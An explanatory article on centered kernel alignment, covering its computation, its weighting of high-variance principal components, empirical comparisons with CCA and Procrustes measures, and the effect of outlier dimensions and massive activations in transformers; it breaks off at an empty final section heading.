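# How outlier dimensions, the choice of examples and sample size affect centered kernel alignment (CKA)

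## What does CKA measure, and how is a score computed?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar two sets of neural network activations are on the same inputs. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means that both sets arrange the inputs in the same geometric pattern, apart from rotation and overall size. In the common linear version, a score of 0 means that no feature of one set varies linearly with any feature of the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for neural networks. It became popular because it succeeded at matching the corresponding layers of separately trained networks. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists CKA among the most widely used metrics of its kind.

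### Representations, and why researchers compare them

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations. A layer's representation is the matrix of its activations for n inputs, with one row per input. Each row belongs to an example, which may be an image, a text or a single token position within a text. Each column is a feature, also called a unit, neuron, channel or dimension. Neuroscientists call the example a stimulus, and their columns may hold the responses of single neurons, electrodes or voxels of a brain scan.

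Kornblith and colleagues wanted to know whether networks with the same architecture learn similar representations from different random starting weights, whether layers of one architecture correspond to layers of another, and whether different training datasets lead to similar representations. Other researchers soon used CKA to compare wide networks with deep ones and vision transformers with convolutional networks, and to find which layers are responsible when a network forgets an old task (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022, *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) also uses CKA to compare the layers of two convolutional networks with the brain activity of people who had looked at the same photographs. This activity was recorded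 from outside the skull, with fMRI and MEG.

CKA compares two representations of the same examples. For each representation, it builds a table of how similar every example is to every other, then measures how closely the two tables agree. Because the examples are the same, the tables have the same shape even if the representations have different numbers of features. This method also avoids having to match individual features, since feature 17 of one network has no reason to correspond to feature 17 of another.

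### Computing linear CKA

Let X and Y be representations of the same n examples, with p₁ and p₂ features respectively. The computation has four steps.

1. Center each feature: subtract its mean over the n examples.
2. Form the two Gram matrices, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Entry (i, j) of a Gram matrix is the inner product of examples i and j.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by (n − 1)². The result is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC(K, L), which machine-learning researchers first proposed as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent.
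4. Normalise, because HSIC grows with the size of the activations:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, each treated as one long vector. Many papers write HSIC as $\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)/(n-1)^2$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ does the centering of step 1 after the Gram matrices are computed.

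A case with three examples and two features is small enough to do by hand.

| Example | X | X centered | Y | Y centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (7, 6) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | (4, 3) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (1, 6) | (−3, 1) |

The Gram matrices of the centered representations are

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2&0\\-2&4&-2\\0&-2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}10&-2&-8\\-2&4&-2\\-8&-2&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

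The entrywise products of K and L add up to 72, those of K with itself to 40, and those of L with itself to 360. Dividing each sum by (n − 1)² = 4 gives HSIC values of 18, 10 and 90, so the score is 18/√(10 × 90) = 18/30 = 0.6. X and Y differ in which examples are close together. Examples 1 and 3 are the closest pair in X, with a distance of 2 compared with about 3.2 for the other pairs, but the farthest pair in Y, with a distance of 6 compared with about 4.2.

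Centering affects the score a good deal here. Without step 1, the same data give 0.96, mostly because the raw features have means well above zero, which makes the inner product of any two different examples positive in both representations. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) defined centered alignment in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* as a way to choose kernels for classifiers. They showed the effect of centering with two clusters of points that a single line separates perfectly. Centered alignment between the points and their labels was 1 for any mix of the two clusters, while uncentered alignment was only 0.71 when the clusters were of equal size. On a real gene-splicing dataset, the accuracy of different kernels correlated at 0.95 with centered alignment and at −0.45 with uncentered alignment.

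There is a second route to the same number that never forms a Gram matrix. For centered X and Y,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In this form HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every feature of X and every feature of Y. In the example, the first features of X and Y have covariance 3, the second features also have covariance 3, and the cross terms are zero, so HSIC is 9 + 9 = 18 as before.

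The Gram form uses n × n matrices, while the feature form uses matrices of at most p × p, so the more efficient form depends on the numbers of examples and features. With 10,000 examples and 512 features, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries and a feature matrix has at most about 262,000, so the feature form is much more efficient. The Gram form is more efficient for a few hundred brain responses with many thousands of voxels each.

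### What leaves the score unchanged, and what changes it

Adding a constant to a feature does not change the CKA score, because centering removes the constant. Multiplying a whole representation by a nonzero number does not change the score either, because the factor cancels in step 4. Replacing X by XU, where U is an orthogonal matrix, leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, because $XUU^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. This covers rotations, reflections and reorderings of the features, so the score does not depend on how a network's neurons are numbered.

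Rescaling a single feature does change the score. In the worked example, centered Y is centered X with its first feature tripled, and that alone lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. Preprocessing can therefore determine the result. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, note that once every feature has unit variance, the numerator becomes a sum of squared correlations instead of squared covariances. Standardising X and Y in this way makes them identical, and the score returns to 1.

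A general invertible linear map, which may stretch, shear and mix features as long as it can be undone, also changes the score. Researchers disagree about whether it should. If a fully connected layer reads a representation X, replacing X by XA and the layer's weights W by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the layer's output the same, so earlier work argued that a similarity measure should ignore such maps. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such a map can affect training, because gradient descent learns faster along some input directions than others, depending on their scale. They also noted that networks that start from different random weights end up with similar directions of large variation. They argued that scale is therefore informative, and that a measure that ignores it gives the same score to networks that share only directions of large variation as to networks that share only directions of small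 variation.

They also proved that a measure invariant to every invertible linear map is useless when there are too few examples. Suppose X and Y each have n examples and p features, with p at least n, and that the n rows of each are linearly independent. Add p − n rows to X to make a square invertible matrix X′, and do the same for Y to get Y′. Then $A = X'^{-1}Y'$ is invertible and XA = Y. A measure with this invariance must therefore give X and Y the same score against any third representation, whatever X and Y contain. Centering lowers the threshold to p = n − 1, so three examples and two features are enough. Any two centered representations of that size and full rank are related by an invertible map, so such a measure would rate them as identical.

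The theorem matters only when there are about as many features as examples, or more, though wide convolutional layers can have more features than the training set has images. When there are many more examples than features, the preference for CKA depends on the other argument, that variance is meaningful.

### The RBF version and the RV coefficient

The inner product in step 2 is one choice of kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two examples. The main alternative is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

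$$k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 with distance. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. With a small bandwidth only near neighbours count, so that, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) puts it, the score emphasises local, nonlinear structure over global linear geometry. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, which also keeps the score independent of overall scale. With σ equal to the median distance, the worked example scores about 0.74 instead of 0.6.

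RBF CKA can detect relations that linear CKA misses. For example, one representation might be a single feature with values −1, 0 and 1, and a second might hold their squares, 1, 0 and 1. The first determines the second completely, but their covariance is zero, so linear CKA is zero, while RBF CKA is positive. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments. In 2022, Davari and colleagues knew of only one other published paper that had used a nonlinear kernel to compare networks. From here on, CKA without a qualifier means linear CKA.

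Linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which the statistician Yves Escoufier introduced in the early 1970s to extend correlation from single variables to groups of variables. When each side has one feature, the score is the squared correlation r², so a correlation of 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. Josse and Holmes found the coefficient in regular use in ecology and food science, and complained that the literature on kernel measures seemed to have overlooked it. The oversight matters because statisticians had already worked out how the RV coefficient behaves in small samples.

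*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses linear CKA strictly as a description of global geometry, and warns against treating a score as a stand-in for how well two models would do the same task.

### Variance, principal components and the participation ratio

Three quantities that describe a single representation help explain what CKA responds to. The variance of a feature is the sum of its squared deviations from the mean, divided by n − 1. In X, the first feature has deviations 1, 0 and −1, so its variance is 2/2 = 1. The second has deviations 1, −2 and 1, so its variance is 6/2 = 3.

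A principal component is a direction in feature space along which the examples vary. The first component is the direction with the most variance, the second is the direction with the most variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on. The features in X are uncorrelated, so the components lie along the features. The first component of X is feature 2, with 3 of the 4 units of variance, and the first component of Y is feature 1, with 9 of the 12 units. Components don't always line up with features. For example, three examples at (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, −1) vary only along the diagonal, so the first component is the diagonal and accounts for all the variance. The variances along the components are the eigenvalues λᵢ of the covariance matrix.

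The participation ratio summarises how evenly the variance spreads over the components:

$$\gamma=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals 1 when one component has all the variance and p when all p components have equal shares, so researchers use it as an effective number of dimensions. For X it is (1 + 3)²/(1 + 9) = 1.6, and for Y it is (9 + 3)²/(81 + 9), which is also 1.6. Two representations can thus have the same effective dimension even when their variance is largest in different directions. The ratio can also be far below the number of features. With one component of variance 100 and ninety-nine of variance 1, it is about 3.9.

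### Population value and estimate

Everything so far treated the n examples as if they were all there is. Usually they are a sample, and the researcher cares about the similarity of two networks over all inputs of some kind, such as natural photographs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, define this population value by replacing the sum over pairs of examples with an expectation,

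$$\mathcal{H}(k_a,k_b)=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\!\left[k_a(x,x')\,k_b(x,x')\right],$$

where x and x′ are independent draws from the distribution of inputs and the kernels are centered over that whole distribution. Population CKA is this quantity after the same normalisation as before. For brain recordings they take the population to include all the neurons of a region as well, since electrodes reach only some of them.

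The four-step recipe estimates that value, and the estimate is called plug-in CKA. It differs from the population value by chance, and also systematically, because the sum over pairs includes each example's product with itself. In the worked example, these self-products contribute 56 of the 72 in the numerator. Their share shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of examples, n, grows. Debiased CKA leaves the self-products out.

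Cortes and colleagues proved that, when activations are bounded, the gap between the estimate and the population value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Their bound guarantees convergence but is not much use as an error bar. Even with the most favourable constants, it takes about five million examples to bring the bound down to 0.1 at 95 per cent confidence.

Distinguishing the population value from its estimate helps diagnose a suspicious score. A feature with enormous variance dominates both, so adding examples won't help. Self-products inflate only the estimate, and adding examples reduces that inflation. The choice of images changes the population itself, so two laboratories with unlimited data, one using photographs and the other sketches, could correctly report different scores for the same pair of networks.

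## Why do a few high-variance directions decide the score?

Linear CKA compares the principal components of two representations and weights each comparison by the variances of both components. A direction that has the same variance in both representations therefore counts in proportion to the square of that variance. If one such direction has ten times the variance of another, it counts a hundred times as much.

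### The score as a sum over principal components

Kornblith and colleagues derive this from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into its principal components. Each component of X gives every example a position along it. Let $u_i$ be the list of the n positions along component i, rescaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ be the component's variance. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same quantities for Y. Each Gram matrix is then a sum with one term per component:

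$$K=(n-1)\sum_i\lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top,\qquad L=(n-1)\sum_j\mu_j\,v_jv_j^\top.$$

In HSIC's sum of entrywise products, the pair of terms $u_iu_i^\top$ and $v_jv_j^\top$ contributes the squared inner product $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$, multiplied by the two variances. The factors of n − 1 cancel against the division in HSIC, which leaves

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2.$$

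Components of the same representation are uncorrelated, so HSIC(K, K) is just $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$. Normalising gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

Because $u_i$ and $v_j$ have length 1, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. The features are centered, so this inner product is also the correlation, across examples, between component i of X and component j of Y.

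This method gives the same score as before for the three-example case from the previous section. X has components with variances 3 and 1, and Y has components with variances 9 and 3. The variance-1 component of X correlates perfectly with the variance-9 component of Y, and the two variance-3 components correlate perfectly with each other. The numerator is 1 × 9 + 3 × 3 = 18 and the denominator is √10 × √90 = 30, so the score is 0.6.

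### A third of the variance and five-sixths of the score

Suppose each of two representations has one direction of variance 10 and twenty directions of variance 1. The large direction is the same in both, and the other twenty are unrelated. Each representation has a total variance of 30, so they share a third of their variance. The shared direction contributes 10 × 10 = 100 to the numerator of CKA, and the unrelated directions contribute nothing. The denominator is 10² + 20 × 1² = 120, so CKA is 100/120, or about 0.83.

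Reversing the example gives a very different score. If the twenty small directions are the same and the large one is unrelated, the representations share two-thirds of their variance, but CKA is only 20/120, or about 0.17. (These are population values. In a finite sample, unrelated directions correlate slightly by chance, which raises the score.)

When two representations have the same variances, a direction they share adds to the score the participation ratio multiplied by the square of that direction's share of the variance. Here the participation ratio is 30²/120 = 7.5, so the large direction adds (1/3)² × 7.5 = 0.83. A direction can therefore add a lot to the score while holding little of the variance, provided that the rest is spread thinly over many directions. With a hundred small directions instead of twenty, the large one holds only 9 per cent of the variance, yet two representations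 that share only that direction still score 100/200 = 0.5. When the first principal component of each representation holds nearly all the variance, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) notes that CKA approaches the squared cosine between those two components.

### How other measures weight variance

CKA largely replaced an older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one from each representation, that correlate as strongly as possible, regardless of their variance. CCA's mean squared correlation is the double sum above with every variance removed, divided by the number of components.

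Procrustes distance is intermediate between CCA and CKA. It scales both representations to the same overall size, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the mismatch that remains. The quality of the best fit is the normalised Bures similarity (NBS):

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of those same singular values. Without the squaring, a shared direction counts in proportion to its variance. Some researchers convert NBS into an angle and rescale it so that 1 means identical, which gives the angular Procrustes score, $1-\frac{2}{\pi}\arccos(\mathrm{NBS})$.

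The four measures rate the two versions of the example as follows.

| Measure | Only the large direction shared | Only the twenty small directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| NBS | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Angular Procrustes score | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 0.05 | 0.95 |

CKA is the only one of the four measures that rates the first pair as more similar. NBS equals the fraction of variance that is shared, and CCA equals the fraction of directions that are shared.

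### Perturbing one component at a time

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the weighting on five datasets of electrode recordings from monkeys, covering different brain regions and tasks. Each example is one time bin of an experimental condition or trial, except in the inferior temporal dataset. The number of features in the first two datasets is the number of principal components needed to keep 99 per cent of the variance.

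| Region | Examples × features | Task information |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 1,080 × 448 | whether to attend to colour or motion |
| Frontal eye field | 462 × 278 | whether to attend to colour or motion |
| Primary motor cortex | 3,910 × 141 | which of 8 directions the monkey reached in |
| Inferior temporal cortex | 3,200 × 168 | which of 8 object categories an image showed |
| Visual areas V1 and V2 | 270 × 205 | whether an image was texture or noise |

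For each dataset, they replaced the positions along a single principal component k with random noise of the same variance, left the other components alone, and compared the altered dataset with the original. If the noise is nearly uncorrelated with the other components, as it will be when there are many examples, the scores should be

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{NBS}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}.$$

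CKA should therefore fall with the square of the component's variance, and NBS should fall in direct proportion to that variance. The measured scores closely matched both predictions in all five datasets.

In the representation with one large and twenty small directions, randomising the large one would lower CKA from 1 to 0.17 and NBS to 0.67. Randomising one of the small ones would lower CKA only to 0.992 and NBS to 0.967, but it would lower the angular Procrustes score to 0.84, because the arccosine is very steep near 1. Cloos and colleagues found that taking the arccosine of CKA also makes it more sensitive to small components. This makes small losses easier to see but can't correct a ranking, because a pair of networks with a higher CKA than another pair also has a higher angular CKA.

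### High scores without the task information

The same team then asked how high a synthetic dataset could score while lacking information that the monkeys needed for the task. They started with noise in the same shape as the recordings and adjusted its entries by gradient descent until its similarity score with the recordings was close to 1. During this optimization, they trained a linear classifier to read the task information from the synthetic data and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the recordings.

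For the frontal eye field, a linear classifier never read the task information from the synthetic data optimised for CKA as accurately as from the recordings, even as CKA approached 1. The same happened with data optimised for another common measure, ordinary linear regression without regularisation or cross-validation. If CKA were exactly 1, the two datasets would differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, so a linear classifier could do equally well on both. But CKA can come close to 1 while task information is missing, because its squared weighting gives low-variance components little effect on the score. In the recordings, the first component alone was not enough to read the task information, which required several components.

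Whether a score was good depended on the measure and the brain region. Cloos and colleagues recorded the score at which the synthetic data yielded 90 per cent of the task information in the recordings. For the prefrontal recordings, that score ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 could be enough for those recordings, but a score above 0.8 was required for the frontal eye field. When the team compared recurrent networks trained on the colour-and-motion tasks with the two sets of recordings, the ranking of the networks also depended on the measure.

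To find out why, they tracked which components of the recordings were present in the synthetic data at each score. The largest component always appeared first. Optimising for angular Procrustes brought in the smaller ones at much lower scores than optimising for CKA. In a simplified dataset with two components of equal variance, optimising for either measure brought in both together, and the second component lagged under CKA only as its variance shrank. Random Gaussian data with the same variances as the recordings gave nearly the same curves, so the order depends mostly on how the variance is distributed and very little on what the neurons encode.

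These datasets were built to score well, so they show what can be true of a dataset with a high CKA, but not how often it is true of trained networks. Cloos and colleagues also caution that their curves depend on how gradient descent behaves as well as on how the measures behave.

When they optimised CKA and angular Procrustes similarity together on the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but a high CKA could come with a much lower Procrustes score. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* by Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proves a related theoretical result. If the Procrustes distance between two representations is small, linear readouts from them must agree closely on average. Close average agreement between readouts implies a small Procrustes distance only when the participation ratio is low.

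### Deleting components from BERT

Earlier evidence came from language models. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a similarity measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and only to those. They took the last layer of BERT base, a 2018 language model with 768 features per layer, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the lowest-variance ones. After each deletion they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using only the remaining components. They counted a change as detectable once the distance between the original and reduced representations exceeded the usual distance between two BERT models trained from different random seeds.

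| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the representation. By the time CKA detected the damage, only about 23 of the 768 components were left, and the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, which would be 50 per cent accurate.

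The decomposition explains the delay. Deleting components leaves the others as they were, so the CKA between the original and the reduced representation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{\text{kept}}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{\text{all}}\lambda_i^2}}.$$

In the example with one large direction, deleting all twenty small ones removes two-thirds of the variance but leaves CKA at √(100/120), or 0.91. The NBS formula doesn't square the variances, so NBS drops to √(10/30), or 0.58.

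Removing the highest-variance component can lower CKA sharply. When Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, removed only this component from a representation, CKA with the original fell to 0.27. By the formula above, the component therefore held about 93 per cent of the summed squared variance. The other components still held more than noise. When Raju split the remaining features into random halves, the distances between examples in one half correlated at 0.95 with those in the other. This correlation measures consistency within the reduced representation, not its similarity to the original, so it does not contradict the low CKA.

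Ding and colleagues did not conclude that CKA was the worst measure overall. They also ranked representations by distance from the most accurate one and checked how well this ranking matched the loss of accuracy. For language models, the rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, depended on what varied between the representations.

| What varied | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
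|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and training seed | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted components and training seed | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed, with accuracy on unusual sentences | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

CKA was slightly ahead in comparisons between layers, but clearly behind when the differences lay in small components. Procrustes distance was close to the best measure in every row, so the team recommended it. No measure did well on two harder tests of language models, which varied both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds.

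### The case for weighting by variance

Kornblith and colleagues chose the weighting deliberately. Besides the arguments about training in the previous section, they pointed out that distances between examples depend mainly on the large components, and that these distances are useful in practice. For example, style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a painting, works by matching activations inside a trained network.

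Their main evidence was a matching test. They trained ten copies of a small ten-layer convolutional network from different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer of another copy and counted how often it was in the same position. They left out the final output layer, so guessing among the other nine would succeed about 11 per cent of the time. They then repeated the test on the encoders of ten translation transformers with twelve sublayers each, taking activations at four points within a sublayer. The table gives the percentage of correct matches.

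| Measure | Convolutional network | Transformer, after normalisation | after scaling | after attention or feed-forward step | after residual sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| CCA after dropping small components | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
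| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |

On the convolutional networks, CKA was almost perfect and the CCA measures did little better than guessing. This is strong evidence that the large components of those networks reflect what a layer does, and that the small ones differ from seed to seed. On the transformers, however, all three CCA measures beat linear CKA at three of the four points. CKA was ahead only after the scaling step, where the network multiplies each feature by a learned factor. At that point, the sizes of the features hold information that CCA discards.

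Kornblith and colleagues also compared the directions in two convolutional networks and found that only those with large variance matched. In the layer just before the output, about ten directions matched, the same as the number of classes. A classifier has to separate its classes, and in that layer the separation accounts for much of the variance, so variance is a good guide to the layer's function.

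Harvey and colleagues later gave the weighting a more exact justification. Suppose that something downstream, such as the next layer or another brain region, has to reproduce a target value for each example from a weighted sum of the features. Let z be the list of n targets and w the weights. The reader chooses w to match the targets while paying a cost b for large weights:

$$\max_w\;\frac{1}{n}z^\top Xw-\frac{b}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

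The best weights are $w=X^\top z/(bn)$, so the reader outputs $Xw=Kz/(bn)$. If the target follows a principal component, the output is proportional to that component's variance, because a faint signal would need large weights to amplify it. If the targets are random and uncorrelated between examples, the average agreement between the outputs from X and those from Y, once normalised, is exactly linear CKA.

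If the penalty applies to the size of the readout's output instead of the size of its weights, the same derivation gives the mean squared correlation of CCA. The choice between CKA and CCA therefore depends largely on whether the rest of the system has difficulty using a signal in a low-variance direction. Such a signal is hard to use if the readout is noisy or the connections are limited, but much less so if the next layer has already learned large weights for that direction. The derivation also averages over random targets, which may have little to do with the tasks a network performs.

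### When variance is a poor guide to importance

Variance can be a misleading measure of what a network uses, because one piece of information can account for more of it than another that the network uses equally. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to give two answers at once. The easy answer was the value of one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks gave both answers perfectly on new inputs, and each answer determined exactly one output, but the easy answer accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the output. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy answer, and almost no trace of the hard one.

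Part of the difference came from the order of learning. When the team trained a network on the hard answer first, the gap narrowed, though the easy answer still dominated. Another part came from the many ways to compute a hard answer. Counting every pattern of the four relevant inputs as part of the hard answer closed the gap, but only in the networks that had learned the hard answer first. A property's share of the variance also depended on how common it was in the training data and, in transformers, on its place in the output sequence. Given the decomposition of CKA, two networks that agreed on the easy answer would still get a high score even if they encoded the hard one completely differently. The later *Representation biases* (2025), by Lampinen and others, warns that principal component analysis and related methods direct attention to only some of the information a system uses.

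More recent measurements suggest that the weighting also matters outside such controlled settings. In two LLaMA 2 chat models, *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that changes in CKA from layer to layer closely followed changes in the top three principal components, but the match disappeared when the top ten were included. The effect was milder in brain data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared CKA with a standard method that correlates the distances between examples, and the two methods correlated at 0.91 across brain regions. However, CKA gave higher alignment than the other method in a part of the visual cortex where a few components dominate, and lower alignment in early visual areas, where the variance is spread over many. The study used debiased CKA estimates,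 so removing sampling bias had not removed the effect of the weighting.

The weighting matters more when variance is unevenly distributed. When all components have similar variances, CKA and NBS weight them almost equally, so it matters little whether variance tracks importance. When one component dominates, the score is only as informative as that component, which may separate the classes, as in the last layers of an image classifier, or may come from a single oversized channel in a transformer or a handful of unusual images. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish such cases by splitting a table of similarities between examples into a core that the task requires and a remainder that can vary without affecting the task. It finds that CKA is sensitive to the remainder, but that a corrected comparison can recover the core when the task is hard enough.

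## What do the outlier dimensions of transformers do to CKA?

In many transformers, one or two features hold most of a layer's variance and can determine its CKA scores almost alone. These features may be outlier dimensions, whose values are unusually large or variable at most tokens, or they may have massive activations, which are huge values at only a few tokens, usually the first token of a text. Centering removes the part of these values that is constant across examples, but the part that varies remains, and CKA weights it by the square of its variance.

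### Where the large values occur

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found outlier dimensions in six models of the BERT family. They looked at LayerNorm, the last step of each BERT layer. LayerNorm first rescales a token's activations to mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies each feature by a learned factor γ and adds a learned bias β:

$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\hat{x}_i+\beta_i.$$

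They counted a feature as an outlier if its γ and β both lay at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT base has two such features out of 768, features 308 and 381. Setting γ and β to zero for these two features in all 12 layers changed only 48 numbers but raised the model's loss at filling in hidden words from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random features raised it only to 2.31. But when the team disabled the two outlier features before training BERT further on individual tasks, it lost less than 3 points on each.

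*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the second phenomenon. It defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the layer's median magnitude. In LLaMA 2 7B, a Meta model from 2023, massive activations occur in only two of the 4,096 features, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They average about 2,557 in one feature and −1,507 in the other, while the median magnitude is 0.2. They appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30.

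Setting these few values to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 69 to 37 per cent, but replacing them with their averages left it at 69 per cent. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the values but not on how they vary from text to text. Sun and colleagues concluded that the values act as fixed biases, which direct attention in later layers towards the tokens where they occur.

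Outlier dimensions and massive activations can occur in different features of the same model. Using an earlier definition of outlier features that requires large values at many tokens, Sun and colleagues found ten in LLaMA 2 7B, and neither of the model's two massive features was among them. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) draws the same distinction and reports that outlier dimensions in the last layer have a separate function, helping to predict common words. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) had already linked BERT's outliers to word frequency.

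Massive activations remain common in newer models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that the first position triggers them in nearly every model tested, regardless of the token. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention step applies the same linear map to it in every text. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves and end up in a similar state. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the jump in activation size to one layer's feed-forward block and the normalisation just before it.

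The values in outlier dimensions vary widely between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. Where the middle layers had very large values, one or two principal components were enough to cover 50 to 90 per cent of the variance, while models whose activations grew gradually needed hundreds. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that variance collapses onto a few directions in the final layer of GPT-2 models but in the middle layer of Qwen models. The final layers of the Pythia and Qwen models had participation ratios between 23 and 113.

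### Constant offsets and variation

LayerNorm's β adds the same amount to a feature at every token, so it has no effect on CKA, but γ affects CKA because it multiplies the feature's standard deviation.

Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It has no centering step, so it responds to both a feature's mean and its variation across examples. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured it between random pairs of tokens in four language models with 768 features each. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, the average cosine was 0.98, and a single feature contributed 99.6 per cent of it. In the last layer, the top feature had a mean of 180, which centering would remove, while the other features averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

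They also checked whether such features determine which pairs of tokens look most similar. After removing the top feature from the last layer, they calculated how much of the variation in the original cosines the new cosines explained. It was 82 per cent for GPT-2, 21 per cent for BERT and 3 per cent for XLNet. Removing three features from GPT-2 lowered its figure to 23 per cent.

These results don't carry over directly to CKA. Suppose that a feature has mean m and that its values at two tokens are m + a and m + b. Its contribution to the uncentered inner product is

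$$(m+a)(m+b)=m^2+m(a+b)+ab,$$

and centering leaves only ab. With m = 180, a deviation of 1 at one token changes the uncentered product by 180, so a large offset also magnifies small variations. A feature can therefore dominate cosine similarity, including the differences between pairs, and hardly affect CKA. To know what it does to CKA, one has to measure its variance.

*Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) represents each text by its first token, a marker that is the same for every text. Before the first layer, this token has the same vector in every text, so centering leaves a matrix of zeros. The study obtained a CKA close to zero between the first layer's input and output because the input doesn't vary, not because the layer changes it greatly.

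### How much variance is enough

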